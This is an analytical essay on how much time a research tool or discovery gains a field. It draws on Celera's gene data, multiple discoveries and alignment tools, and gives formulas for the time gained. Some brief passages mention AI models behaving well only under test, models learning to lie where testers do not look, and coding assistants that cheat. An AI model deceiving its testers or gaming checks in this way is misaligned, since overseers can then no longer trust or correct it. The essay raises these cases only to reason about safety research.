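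In the meantime Celera controlled them by contract. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for free in non-commercial research, but users could not pass them on, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. Pharmaceutical companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access. Venter said that his customers knew the data would be public within two years, and that "They didn't want to wait for it." Buyers have rarely been so open about paying to get something sooner. But the fees reflect only what earlier access was worth to the companies, not any benefit to patients or other researchers.

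Williams compared 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in the same year. She counted the later articles on each gene, recorded whether anyone had linked the gene to a trait or disease, and checked whether laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on it.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Gap | Gap after allowing for earlier articles |
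|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Any recorded link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 16.2 points | 15.8 points |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |

The last column adjusts for selection. Part of the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were on average less promising. Williams used the number of articles about each gene before 2001 as a sign of its promise. This adjustment removes more than half of the gap in articles but hardly changes the gap in recorded links. She puts the loss at 20 to 30 per cent across the various outcomes, though the adjusted gap for articles alone is nearer 15 per cent of the average.

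She then followed individual genes over time, which removes any fixed difference in promise between genes. The number of articles about a gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed at about the new level. There was no sudden burst, as there might have been if researchers had held back finished studies until the restriction ended.

The most useful comparison for estimating time gained is between Celera's genes that the public project freed in 2002 (1,047 genes) and the remaining 635, which it freed in 2003. Earlier articles on the genes did not predict which ones came later, so the year looks close to random. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but the share of genes with a recorded link to a trait was still lower in the 2003 group years later.

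A simple one-year delay would be enough to produce this lasting gap. Suppose researchers find links for a further three per cent of the genes in each group every year. A group that starts a year late will then be three percentage points behind in 2004, 2006 and 2008, although it has never lost more than one year. The gap will close only when there are few links left to find. Williams tested for this by comparing the genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003, measuring the second group one year later each time, and found no statistically significant difference. Her results are therefore consistent with a loss of one year of research for each year of restriction. The test can't exclude a somewhat longer or shorter delay, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

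The restriction's effect on academics is harder to explain, because Celera allowed them to use the data. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to commercialise their results and not wanted to negotiate with Celera after spending money on the research. Celera could also learn a company's idea during negotiations and develop a rival product. So licence terms can discourage research even when the data is nominally free, and a funder who pays for a dataset should probably consider the licence as well as the data.

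Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than the study's comparison suggests. Williams calculates that there would have been about 1,400 more articles and 40 more diagnostic tests if Celera's genes had done as well as the others. This calculation uses the unadjusted gaps between the two groups and doesn't account for such switching, so the figures are better read as an upper estimate.

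The other limitation is that Celera may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. The public project had planned to finish by 2005, but moved the date to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If competition caused that change, researchers got most genes sooner but some on worse terms, and Williams does not try to estimate the net effect. She suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release the data. Buying out a restriction in this way can unblock researchers without a new tool. Kremer, whose O-ring model appeared earlier, had proposed the same idea for patents in 1998.

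### Why gene patents did not have the same effect

Property rights slowed later research in the cases of the mice and the Celera genes, but *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that patents on human genes did not. The study matched the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment.

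Genes that were later patented had looked more valuable even before the patents. This selection runs in the opposite direction from Celera's, and would have made patents look good for research in a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes. To avoid this bias, Sampat and Williams compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so similar applications can get different decisions. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on follow-on work.

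An average effect of about zero could hide harm to research on some genes and help to research on others. The average also concerns patents, which restrict researchers differently from contracts. A patent application publishes the sequence it claims, so other scientists can read it and begin work, whereas Celera's customers and users had to accept a contract before they could handle the data. Academics may also ignore patents that nobody enforces against them. It is harder to ignore a contract they have signed, or to do without a mouse they have to obtain from someone else. These explanations fit the evidence, but none has been established as the reason for the difference.

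A legal restriction is therefore poor evidence of a bottleneck. Better evidence is what researchers have to do in practice to get the input, and whether people have given up trying to get it.

### AlphaFold, which everyone received at once

AlphaFold, the best-known recent research tool, is harder to evaluate than a collection of cell lines. Developed by the AI company Google DeepMind, it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind released the software in 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put a large collection of predicted structures online for anyone to use.

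Biologists everywhere got access at the same time, so no group was left waiting who could serve as a comparison. Comparing users with non-users would again introduce selection bias, since well-funded groups are probably more likely to be users.

A better comparison might be between proteins. AlphaFold adds little for a protein whose structure biologists had already solved, and its predictions are more reliable for some proteins than for others. If research since 2021 has grown most on proteins that had no structure before and now have a good one, access to the predictions is a likely cause. As with Celera's genes, though, biologists may have just moved from badly predicted proteins to well predicted ones.

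The choice of outcome also matters. An evaluator could count the new structures that laboratories solve by experiment, but predictions can raise or lower that count. They can raise it by giving researchers a starting model for interpreting their measurements. A good prediction can also make the experiment unnecessary, in which case a fall in the count would be a sign of success. Articles, patents and clinical use measure different things and appear after different delays.

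A tool's developer generally has the best records of who uses it and the most to gain from a favourable evaluation. So it matters who paid for the evaluation and whether outsiders can repeat the analysis. This applies to AI companies as much as to the founders of focused research organisations.

### Shared tools in alignment research

Alignment researchers also depend on shared resources, and most of these have reached everybody at once too. Three of them show the range.

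TransformerLens is a software library that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, started in 2022. It loads language models whose weights are public and lets the user record the numbers passing through each layer, or change some of them and see how the output changes. Before that, researchers outside companies with their own tools had to write much of the code themselves, and often rewrite it for each new family of models. The library made many small experiments quick enough for a student to try in an afternoon.

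Gemma Scope saves people computation as well as programming. Google DeepMind released it in 2024 as a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of language models with public weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the activity inside a larger model as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a city or a change of tone. A university group can manage to train one good autoencoder, but training them for every layer of several models is much harder. Gemma Scope lets a group skip that step and start by looking at the features.

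Inspect helps researchers who test models from the outside. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, published it in 2024. A test of an AI model needs a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them (often with access to a computer), and a rule for scoring the attempts. Inspect supplies standard parts for each and logs what the model does. Laboratories had been writing their own testing systems, so repeating another group's test was laborious and could easily produce a different score because of incidental differences between the systems.

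All three remove work that many people were repeating. As Amdahl's law implies, the speedup for existing projects depends on the share of their time that this work took. The mouse study suggests that newcomers may matter more than this speedup. A physics student who would never have written the code can now run an experiment, but records of time saved don't include that student.

The research made possible in this way may not all have been worth doing. Sparse autoencoders, for example, became one of the most popular subjects in interpretability, but in March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results when it used them for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes, which are little more than a weighted sum of a model's internal activity fitted to labelled examples, did better. The team made further work on sparse autoencoders a lower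 priority.

Gemma Scope may still have been worth releasing. Autoencoders may be good for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, which a probe trained on labelled examples can't do. Shared tools also save time by helping a field find out sooner that a method is weaker than people had hoped. But the count of follow-on work includes every article that used the released autoencoders, even those on applications where a simpler method would have worked better. A tool that makes one approach very easy may even draw researchers away from better approaches that lack ready-made tools.

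### From use to effect

Software projects usually report downloads, and sometimes citations or contributors. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the software. Automated systems often download a library again each time they test code, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads, while a hundred students sharing a copy on a university server may account for one. Citations undercount users when researchers don't cite the software they use.

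Even a perfect count of users would not show what they would have done otherwise. Without Inspect, a user might have spent a week adapting another framework or might have dropped the project, and usage figures don't distinguish these cases. A tool may be popular partly because it was the best of several adequate choices, in which case it saves each user little time.

The natural experiments do better because they include people or materials without the improved access, but an effect of access is not the same as time gained. The Celera comparison comes closest to measuring time gained, since it shows one group of genes running about a year behind another. The cell-line study shows 68 per cent more citations, which could come from discoveries that would otherwise have been made later or never, or from extra studies of little interest. To convert that figure into months, one would need to know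 how many of the citations came from each.

None of the studies shows that the later research was worth doing. The closest any of them comes to a practical benefit is diagnostic tests, and Williams records only whether a laboratory offers a test, not whether it has improved anyone's health. In alignment, the equivalent would be a developer finding or fixing a real problem in a model because of research that used the tool. Such cases are rare and often secret, so an evaluator would learn little from counting them for now, though tracing a few in detail might be informative.

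It is also uncertain how far effects measured in biology carry over to AI research. Nobody can recreate a lost cell line from its description, but a good programmer can often replace a missing software library in weeks, so any one library should have a smaller effect. Trained components such as Gemma Scope lie in between, because the method is public but repeating the work takes computing power and skilled people. A carefully checked set of human judgements, or records of how a company's unreleased model behaved, would be closer to the cell line in how hard they are to replace.

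Alignment funders could get better evidence at little cost by studying the effect of Gemma Scope, which covers certain Gemma models but not other public models of similar size. An evaluator could check whether research on the covered models grew faster after the release than research on the others, much as Murray and colleagues did with the two kinds of mice. The evaluator would also have to check whether total research across both groups grew, since researchers switching from one model to another could produce the same difference.

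The developers of a new tool could do better still by drawing lots for early access. Most releases go through a trial period with a limited number of users. If more groups apply than the developers can support, they could ask all the applicants what they plan to do, choose among them at random, and see six months later how far each has got. Groups that lost the draw would have to wait a few months, which they would have done anyway. Comparing their progress in those months with that of the groups that won would show how much the lack of the tool had been holding them up.

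## Whether and when someone else would have done it

A lottery for early access to a tool would measure how far it puts its first users ahead of people still waiting, but not how much time the developers saved the field. That depends on whether and when someone else would have built a similar tool, which nobody can observe directly because the developers did build it. The closest evidence comes from cases where two people independently made the same discovery, so either one would have been enough.

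### Discoveries that people made twice

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of his competitor Elisha Gray. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880. Sociologists call it a multiple discovery when two or more people or teams independently reach the same result. Such discoveries are common, according to Brian Potter, a technology writer quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

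In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, in "Are Inventions Inevitable?". They concluded that inventions are largely inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries with only one discoverer need explaining. He had examined more than 260 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer turn out to repeat forgotten work, and others may seem that way because a scientist dropped the same project after reading a rival's article.

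For estimating time gained, how far apart independent discoveries were matters more than how many there were. In about a fifth of Merton's multiples, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. In that third, the first discoverer may have gained the field a decade, even though the list was meant to show that such discoveries were inevitable.

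The lists also cannot show how common multiples are. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove only that several people can have the same idea, because they don't come from a full survey of ideas. Historians search hardest for rivals to famous discoverers, and famous discoveries may be unusual in other ways too.

There is also a dispute over what counts as the same discovery. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn examined twelve men whom historians credit with some part in discovering the conservation of energy, most working in the 1830s and 1840s. He found that hardly any two had said the same thing. Some had measured the work that engines do, while others had speculated about a single force behind all of nature. They look like co-discoverers because later physicists recognised their results as parts of one principle. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine,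 describes decades of sometimes fierce debate about where to draw this line, since two people can reach an identical idea by different routes and put it in different words.

For unblocking research, two results are again substitutes if either would meet the downstream researchers' need. The results of some of Kuhn's twelve were poor substitutes for each other. An engineer who wanted to compare two steam engines could not have used a philosophical essay on the unity of forces to do so.

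### Evidence from ordinary research

Evidence from surveys and databases depends less on famous cases. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published a survey of more than 1,700 American academic scientists. Just over 60 per cent said someone else had published their results first at least once in their careers, and about one in six said this had happened more than twice.

These figures cover whole careers, so they are compatible with a low risk for any single article. Suppose that a scientist has written thirty articles, each with the same chance that a rival published the same work first. A 62 per cent chance of this happening at least once then requires only about a 3 per cent chance for each article. The survey also relies on the scientists' own judgement that the rival's work was the same as theirs.

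In structural biology, it is easy to judge whether two teams made the same discovery. Researchers deposit each new protein structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the date and usually keeps the structure confidential until the article appears. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein looked for teams that had deposited the same protein, or a nearly identical one, before either team's structure became public, so neither could have copied the other. The archive also shows which team was first.

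The losing teams were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish at all and 18 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20 per cent fewer citations. They still got about 45 per cent of the two articles' combined citations. So the losing team usually finishes, and biologists would have had the structure soon after even if the winner had never started.

This holds only for structures that two teams were already solving. The archive has no record of a team that would have started three years later, or one that heard a rumour and gave up before depositing anything, so the number of races understates how many structures someone else would eventually have solved. But the field also makes research look more replaceable than it usually is, because "find the structure of this protein" is an unusually clear goal that any well-equipped laboratory can adopt.

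Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, developed a way to find recent multiples in any subject. He searched for articles that appeared at about the same time and that later authors regularly cite together, in the same brackets, as the source of one finding. His first search found nearly 600 simultaneous discoveries. He then used pairs in which one team worked at a university and the other at a company, and found that later patents were 23 per cent less likely to cite the university's article than the company's.

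Two versions of one discovery can therefore reach different people. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) similarly says that scientists often overlook a new idea when it first appears, and that a second discoverer makes the field more likely to notice it. So if downstream researchers overlook a rival's result, the baseline date may fall years after the rival first publishes it.

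### Why 58 per cent and 37 per cent are both right

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of multiples. Imagine a tree with 1,000 apples, and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up at random and grasp one. Some apples attract several hands and some none. The number of hands on each apple follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often independent chance events coincide. If the average number of hands is μ, the probability that an apple attracts exactly k of them is

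P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

Here μ is 1, which gives these numbers:

| Hands on the apple | Apples | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 80 |

The 1,000 people grasp 632 apples between them, and 368 of those apples, or 58 per cent, are held by one person. A historian who listed these discoveries would conclude that most had a single discoverer, although only 37 per cent of the people hold an apple alone. The percentages differ because an apple held by three people appears once in the historian's list but accounts for three people with rivals.

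A researcher who wants to know whether someone else would have done the same work is in the position of one of the people reaching for an apple, so the relevant figure is 37 per cent, the chance that nobody else reaches for the same apple. One person's choice hardly affects what the other 999 do, so the number of others reaching for that apple still averages 1, and the chance of none is e^(−1), or 0.37.

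The psychologist Dean Simonton tested such models in the late 1970s on a collection of 579 multiples, including 449 discoveries made twice and 104 made three times. A Poisson distribution with μ = 0.8 predicts 435 and 116, which is close. With that value, a discoverer has a 45 per cent chance of having no rival. Fitting the same distribution to Merton's collection gives a μ of about 1.4 and a 25 per cent chance of having no rival.

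Simonton argued that chance alone can produce the pattern, so we don't have to assume that discoveries made by several people were inevitable or that people who made one alone were geniuses. But we can learn little about any particular project from the good fit. Simonton later ran six simulations that added factors such as news of other people's successes and failures and differences in how hard problems are. All six reproduced the counts of multiples, but they gave different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes, so we can't tell from the lists how often an idea would have gone undiscovered.

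The chance that a discoverer has no rival depends heavily on the problem. Suppose that half of all problems attract 1.8 discoverers on average and the other half attract 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but nine in ten discoverers work on the popular problems. A randomly chosen discoverer has a 23 per cent chance of having no rival. Someone who knows which kind of problem it is can estimate the chance much more accurately, because it is 17 per cent for a popular problem and 82 per cent for a neglected one.

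### Discoveries that waited for decades

In *Leading The Parade*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most famous discoverers to the person who marches at the front of a parade. If the leader turned down a side street, the others would carry on along the planned route. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so in his view neither brought it forward by much. He thinks people who want to make a difference should study discoverers whose work others would not soon have done.

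Wentworth's main counterexample is Claude Shannon's information theory, which showed, among other things, that a channel's capacity can be measured in the same units whatever kind of message it carries. The closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about twenty years old, and Wentworth knows of no new instrument, data or demand that suddenly made the problem easier. He infers that the core ideas would probably have taken decades to appear without Shannon.

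In 2024 he asked readers of the forum LessWrong for more *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* and tentatively suggested special relativity, penicillin and Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease. The replies show how hard such claims are to establish. One person quoted Einstein's opinion that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905". They proposed general relativity instead, because the few people who came close to it were arguably following Einstein's work. Another pointed out that it is hard to verify that a discovery was a lone one unless it was neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were.

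Mendel's case also shows why being early may gain nothing. Biologists took up his laws only after several scientists rediscovered them decades later. A participant in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* describes a similar case, that of the geneticist Barbara McClintock. In the 1940s she argued from crosses of maize plants that some genetic elements change their position. Most of her colleagues dismissed the idea, and much of the field could not or would not use it until molecular biologists confirmed it by other means in the 1960s and 1970s.

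One sign Wentworth looks for is a long gap between the ingredients and the discovery, but this can mislead. The scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, as Potter notes in a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints. Yet Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the maser independently in Moscow at about the same time, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize. Perhaps an ingredient was missing until wartime radar gave physicists equipment and experience that few of them had had before.

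Wentworth also infers too much from there being two discoverers. He writes that if two people invented calculus at about the same time, it would be surprising if nobody else was close to inventing it. But in the Poisson model with μ = 0.5, there is a 61 per cent chance of no third discoverer even when two are known. Both discoverers may have come from a small group of exceptionally able people in which nobody else could have done it.

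But he is right to ask how many years the discovery would have taken without its discoverer. He proposes going through a long list of discoveries, estimating the delay for each in months, years or decades, and sorting them. He knew of nobody who had done this. Until somebody does, we have historical examples of both long and short delays but no reliable average.

### Turning a chance into a date

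A forecast for a new project needs an explicit assumption about how soon others would produce the same result. The simplest is a constant yearly rate, r. If r is 0.5, other teams would produce the result after two years on average, though it might take them two months or ten years. The chance that they have not produced it after t years is e^(−rt).

Suppose that a team could release the result today and that it stays useful until a deadline T years away. The time gained is the wait for somebody else's version, cut off at the deadline. Its expected value comes from adding up, over every moment until T, the chance that the result would still be missing:

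expected time gained = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r.

With r = 0.5 and T = 4 this is (1 − 0.135)/0.5, or 1.7 years. Other rates and deadlines give:

| Yearly rate of others | Deadline in 2 years | Deadline in 4 years | Deadline in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

The deadline hardly matters when others are quick, because they would deliver long before it. If they are slow, the time gained is nearly the whole period up to the deadline, so whether r is 0.1 or 0.05 makes little difference to a project with two years left.

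The formula overstates the time gained by a team that has not started yet. If the work takes a year and r = 0.5, there is a 39 per cent chance that somebody else will finish first. Counting those cases as no gain cuts the expected time gained with a four-year deadline by almost half, from 1.7 years to 0.9.

One way to estimate the rate is to list the teams that might do the work, estimate a rate for each and add them up. Another is to use how long people have already failed. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a 2020 talk to students at Stanford, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris used Laplace's law of succession to forecast advanced AI, and the same rule can supply a rough rate for a missing tool. It treats each year of trying as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance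 of success within the next n + 1 years is 50%. A tool that people have tried and failed to build for eight years has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing next year. For the twenty years before Shannon, the rule gives 1 in 22, which fits Wentworth's guess that the wait would have lasted decades.

The rule counts only years in which people were really trying. If a gap has been open for ten years but nobody worked on it until last spring, the years before that are no evidence that it is hard to fill. For AI, Shlegeris got a median wait of about 60 years when he counted calendar years since 1960, but ten or less when he counted the years of work researchers had put in, because there are now so many more researchers.

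Adding up the rates of several teams also assumes their efforts are independent. Suppose three teams each have a rate of 0.2. If they are independent, the combined rate is 0.6 and the expected wait up to a four-year deadline is 1.5 years. But suppose all three rely on the same method, which has an even chance of working. If it works, each team's rate is 0.4; otherwise, none of them will ever deliver. Each team's average rate is still 0.2, but the expected wait is now 2.4 years, because there is an even chance of waiting until the deadline.

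A fourth team can claim those 2.4 years only if its method differs from the one the other three use, because then its success does not imply that they are succeeding too. If it uses the same method, it can succeed only when that method works, and then the other three would take just 0.8 years. People who enter a crowded area with its most popular method should therefore expect to save little time even when they succeed.

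Worse substitutes also reduce the time gained. Suppose others would produce an equally good tool at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a cruder version that gives users 60 per cent of the benefit at a rate of 1 a year. With a four-year deadline, the expected wait for the equally good tool is 2.8 years. If each year with only the cruder version counts as 0.4 of a year gained, the total falls to 1.6 years. This result is sensitive to the 60 per cent figure, which an estimator can get only by asking downstream researchers what they would do with the cruder version.

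All these rates depend on how many people keep trying. Merton points out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If a funder cuts the number of teams to avoid duplication, a discovery that looked inevitable may no longer be certain. If five independent teams each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem before the deadline, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. Any one team adds only 7 points to the chance the other four would have had without it. Each team might reasonably decide that it is replaceable and leave, but if four of them do, the chance drops to 30 per cent.

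### Signs of replaceability in AI alignment

Alignment has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so people use indirect signs to judge how soon others would do a piece of work. Four of these signs come up often.

- Commercial demand. An AI company that sells a customer-service assistant loses business when the assistant insults people, so it will pay to prevent this. It has less reason to pay for public goods, or for work on dangers that its present products do not pose.
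- The number of capable teams. What counts is who could begin within a few months, including groups in neighbouring fields. For research on the largest models this may be a handful of companies, because outsiders lack the computing power or the access.
- How easily someone can state the problem. "Make the model refuse these requests without refusing harmless ones" is a goal that a newcomer can adopt in an afternoon and measure by the evening. If only three people can explain what would count as progress, there are few possible rivals.
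- Whether the work requires unusual beliefs. Someone who doubts that AI systems could ever deceive their developers is unlikely to spend two years on detecting it. As such beliefs spread, so does the supply of people willing to do the work, and an estimate that was right in 2020 may now be much too optimistic about the time gained.

None of these signs gives a number, and with hindsight people can use them to support almost any conclusion. RLHF, for instance, scores high on commercial demand, yet people still disagree about how soon companies would have adopted it without safety researchers. It is better to write down a rate and a date before starting, then check later whether a rival appeared.

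A sign that nobody else would have done the work soon can also be a reason to doubt its value. If the work depends on an unusual belief, rivals may be staying away because the belief is false. If the problem is hard to state, other researchers may find the solution just as hard to use, as McClintock's colleagues did.

### Whether the problems will solve themselves

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris, who does alignment work himself, gives the most general argument that such work is replaceable. He asks his audience to imagine a campaign to make sure that spaceships to Mars carry enough food. Most possible designs for such a ship would starve the crew, but nobody needs to campaign, because the people who build and board the ship do not want to starve. Likewise, it would be a disaster if everyone bought a car with a gun in the steering wheel that shot the driver, but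 nobody will buy one. He calls this a good default argument, so anyone who thinks AI safety needs special effort has to explain how it differs from these cases.

AI may differ from these examples in several ways. Developers may be unable to see that a model behaves well only while they are testing it, whereas the crew can count the meals before take-off. An AI company that takes a chance with everyone's safety also bears only a small part of the possible loss, while a buyer who can see the gun bears the whole risk. Leaded petrol is a closer comparison than the imaginary car. Its harm was hard to trace and fell mostly on people other than the driver. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for ordinary cars did not stop until 2021. Others may also solve a problem too late. Most transport hazards have killed people before anyone dealt with them, and this way of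 learning fails if the first serious accident leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

Shlegeris himself replies mainly that early work is possible, because researchers can study easier versions of the problem. For example, nobody yet knows how to do something safe and useful even with an infinitely fast computer. He also compares AI to an operating system for a satellite that carries nuclear weapons, and says the system's designers would do far better to think about security at the start than at the end.

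Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was then writing a newsletter about the field, noticed that this leaves out the counterfactual. If others would solve the problem by default, showing that people can work on it now does not show that doing so helps. Shah therefore wanted to summarise the argument as saying that people both can and need to think ahead. Shlegeris preferred the weaker claim that they can, and that it may be valuable even though others might work everything out later. "Need to" implies that the others would not solve the problem in time, while the weaker claim requires only that getting the answer sooner is worth something.

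Shah also thought that research now could help without solving the problem first. It trains people who can analyse later systems, and it gives the field enough credibility for developers to listen. It may also show which systems are dangerous, so that fewer people build them.

He later argued that industry will do more of the safety work if AI progresses gradually. If each generation of systems is only somewhat more capable than the last, a failure that would be catastrophic in a powerful system is likely to appear first in a weak one, where it annoys customers or embarrasses the company. Engineers then have a reason to fix it and an example to work on. Gradual progress therefore raises r for every problem that appears early. If capabilities jump instead, companies may first encounter a problem in a system that is already dangerous, and others' work would come too late even if they were willing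 to do it.

Shah's argument is weakest on what industry would supply. Suppose testers catch a model lying and its developer trains it to stop. The model may become honest, or it may learn to lie only where testers do not look, and for a while either would satisfy customers. Companies would then deliver the cruder substitute at a high rate, and it might hide the need for a better version.

### Theory and experiments

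If companies will fix problems that are visible and profitable to solve, they should leave the more abstract research undone, which is the usual reason for thinking that theory is less replaceable than empirical work. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to run an experiment that makes today's chatbots more reliable. They have less reason to develop a theory of how an AI system might represent its goals, or of how several such systems might fail together, because the theory would be a public good that applies to many kinds of model and might become useful only with systems more powerful than those on sale.

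History only partly supports the idea that theoretical work has few rivals. Information theory apparently had no close rival, but calculus had two inventors. One person with a whiteboard can do theory, whereas an experiment on the largest models needs equipment that few teams have. So researchers in alignment theory have few rivals mostly because few people think the questions are important, and that could change faster than a shortage of laboratories. AI systems may also come to do alignment theory themselves.

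Theory is less replaceable, but it is also harder to know in advance whether a theory will matter, so lower replaceability does not make theory the better choice either. Suppose two projects have a four-year deadline and could both release their results now. One is a test that catches coding assistants when they cheat, which companies want and others would build at a rate of 2 per year. The other is a theorem about the goals of AI systems, which others would prove at a rate of 0.1 per year. The test gains half a year and the theorem 3.3 years. But if the test is nearly certain to be useful and the theorem has a one in ten chance of being relevant to real systems, the theorem's expected gain is a third of a year, which is less than the test's.

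## What the time gained is worth

The value of finishing research early depends entirely on what other people do with the extra time. Getting a test for coding assistants a year early can therefore be much more or less valuable than getting a theorem about AI goals a year early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this idea to discoveries in general in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on AI that surpasses human abilities. He treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. The discoverer should therefore get credit for making the information "available earlier than it otherwise would have been", not for the information itself. A mathematician who solves a problem that has defeated everyone else may still do the world little good if somebody would have solved it soon afterwards.

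Bostrom accepts that getting a solution even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable. He thinks this is most plausible when people use the solution at once, either for some practical end or to build further theory. If they use it for further theory, he adds, that later work must itself be important and urgent. The value of speeding up unblocking research nearly always depends on this condition, so getting even a perfect tool sooner has little value if nothing in its field is urgent. Bostrom also compares the gain with what the same person could have achieved by working on something else.

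The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) defends this view to his colleagues in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, but notices a puzzle. Two of his friends proved Parisi's conjecture, a formula for the average cost of the cheapest way to match workers to jobs when the costs are random. Another team announced a different proof on the same day. Suppose that without either team the proof would have taken ten more years. Each proof seems worthless, because the other would have arrived that day anyway, yet the two together gained ten years. Haggstrom admits that the ten years are pure speculation and that a second proof has some value of its own, but the puzzle doesn't depend on either point.

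The right estimate of the time gained depends on who is deciding what. Suppose that two teams each had an independent 60 per cent chance of success beforehand, and that success by either would gain ten years. A funder considering both would expect to gain 8.4 years, because there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A team that knows the other is already working would expect to add only 2.4 years, because it makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other fails. The teams' separate contributions need not add up to the total. A committee could divide a prize equally between them, but crediting each with five years would not help either team decide whether to start.

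A reader of Haggstrom's post objected, more practically, that we rarely know when anyone will need a result. Google's early method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was then almost a century old. If mathematicians had proved it fifty years later, Google would have lost nothing, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway, as people do in the rest of life. The objection is also weaker for unblocking research than for pure mathematics, because the people who need the result already exist and a funder can ask them when they would use it.

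### The difference between two histories

To put a number on the value, imagine two histories of a field that differ only in when one result arrives. Let Y₁(t) be the output of the downstream researchers in period t if the result comes early, and Y₀(t) their output in the same period if it comes at its baseline date. Let w(t) be what a unit of output is worth in that period. The value of having the result early is

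V = Σ w(t) × [Y₁(t) − Y₀(t)],

where the sum runs over every period from now on. The term in square brackets is the extra work that the field gets done in a period because it already has the result. The weight w(t) turns work into value. It drops to zero after a deadline, and it may fall gradually before that if we care less about distant benefits or are less sure that they will come.

Suppose that 40 researchers work on an agenda and a new tool would raise their output by 25 per cent. A team can deliver it a year before anyone else would. Counting one researcher's output without the tool as one researcher-year per year, the field does 50 researcher-years of work in that year instead of 40. The gain is 10 researcher-years, and it shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions:

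| Assumption | Researchers held up | Rise in output | Time gained | Gain in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 25% | 1 year | 10 |
| A rival is close behind | 40 | 25% | 3 months | 2.5 |
| Few are truly held up | 10 | 25% | 1 year | 2.5 |
| Both | 10 | 25% | 3 months | 0.6 |

Mistakes in the estimates multiply together. Someone who counts every researcher in the field as waiting, and also overlooks a rival who is three months behind, will overstate the gain sixteenfold. The 25 per cent figure may also be too high, because by Amdahl's law it is the most a tool can add when the blocked step takes a fifth of the researchers' time.

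If people need six months to learn the tool, they need them in both histories, so the early history still has a full year's lead. The learning time therefore reduces the gain only if a deadline arrives before the field has had the full benefit of that lead.

After the baseline date, the field has the tool in both histories and works at the same speed. But in the history where the tool came early, the field has done ten more researcher-years of work, and it keeps this lead for as long as there is useful work left. Similarly, Celera genes that became public a year late were still behind years afterwards.

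The gain can also keep growing after the baseline date if the early tool is better than its substitute would have been. Suppose the rival's version would have raised output by only 20 per cent and nobody would have improved it for three years. The early team's version then adds another 2 researcher-years in each of those years, or 6 in all.

### What the other team does instead

The formula leaves out the people who build the tool. Their cost to the agenda is not what they are paid but the best other work that they could have done. Against this we have to set the labour of the team that would otherwise have built it. That team is now free, and whatever it does instead belongs in the calculation as well. If A is the value of the builders' best alternative and F the value of what the freed team does, the net value is

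V − (A − F).

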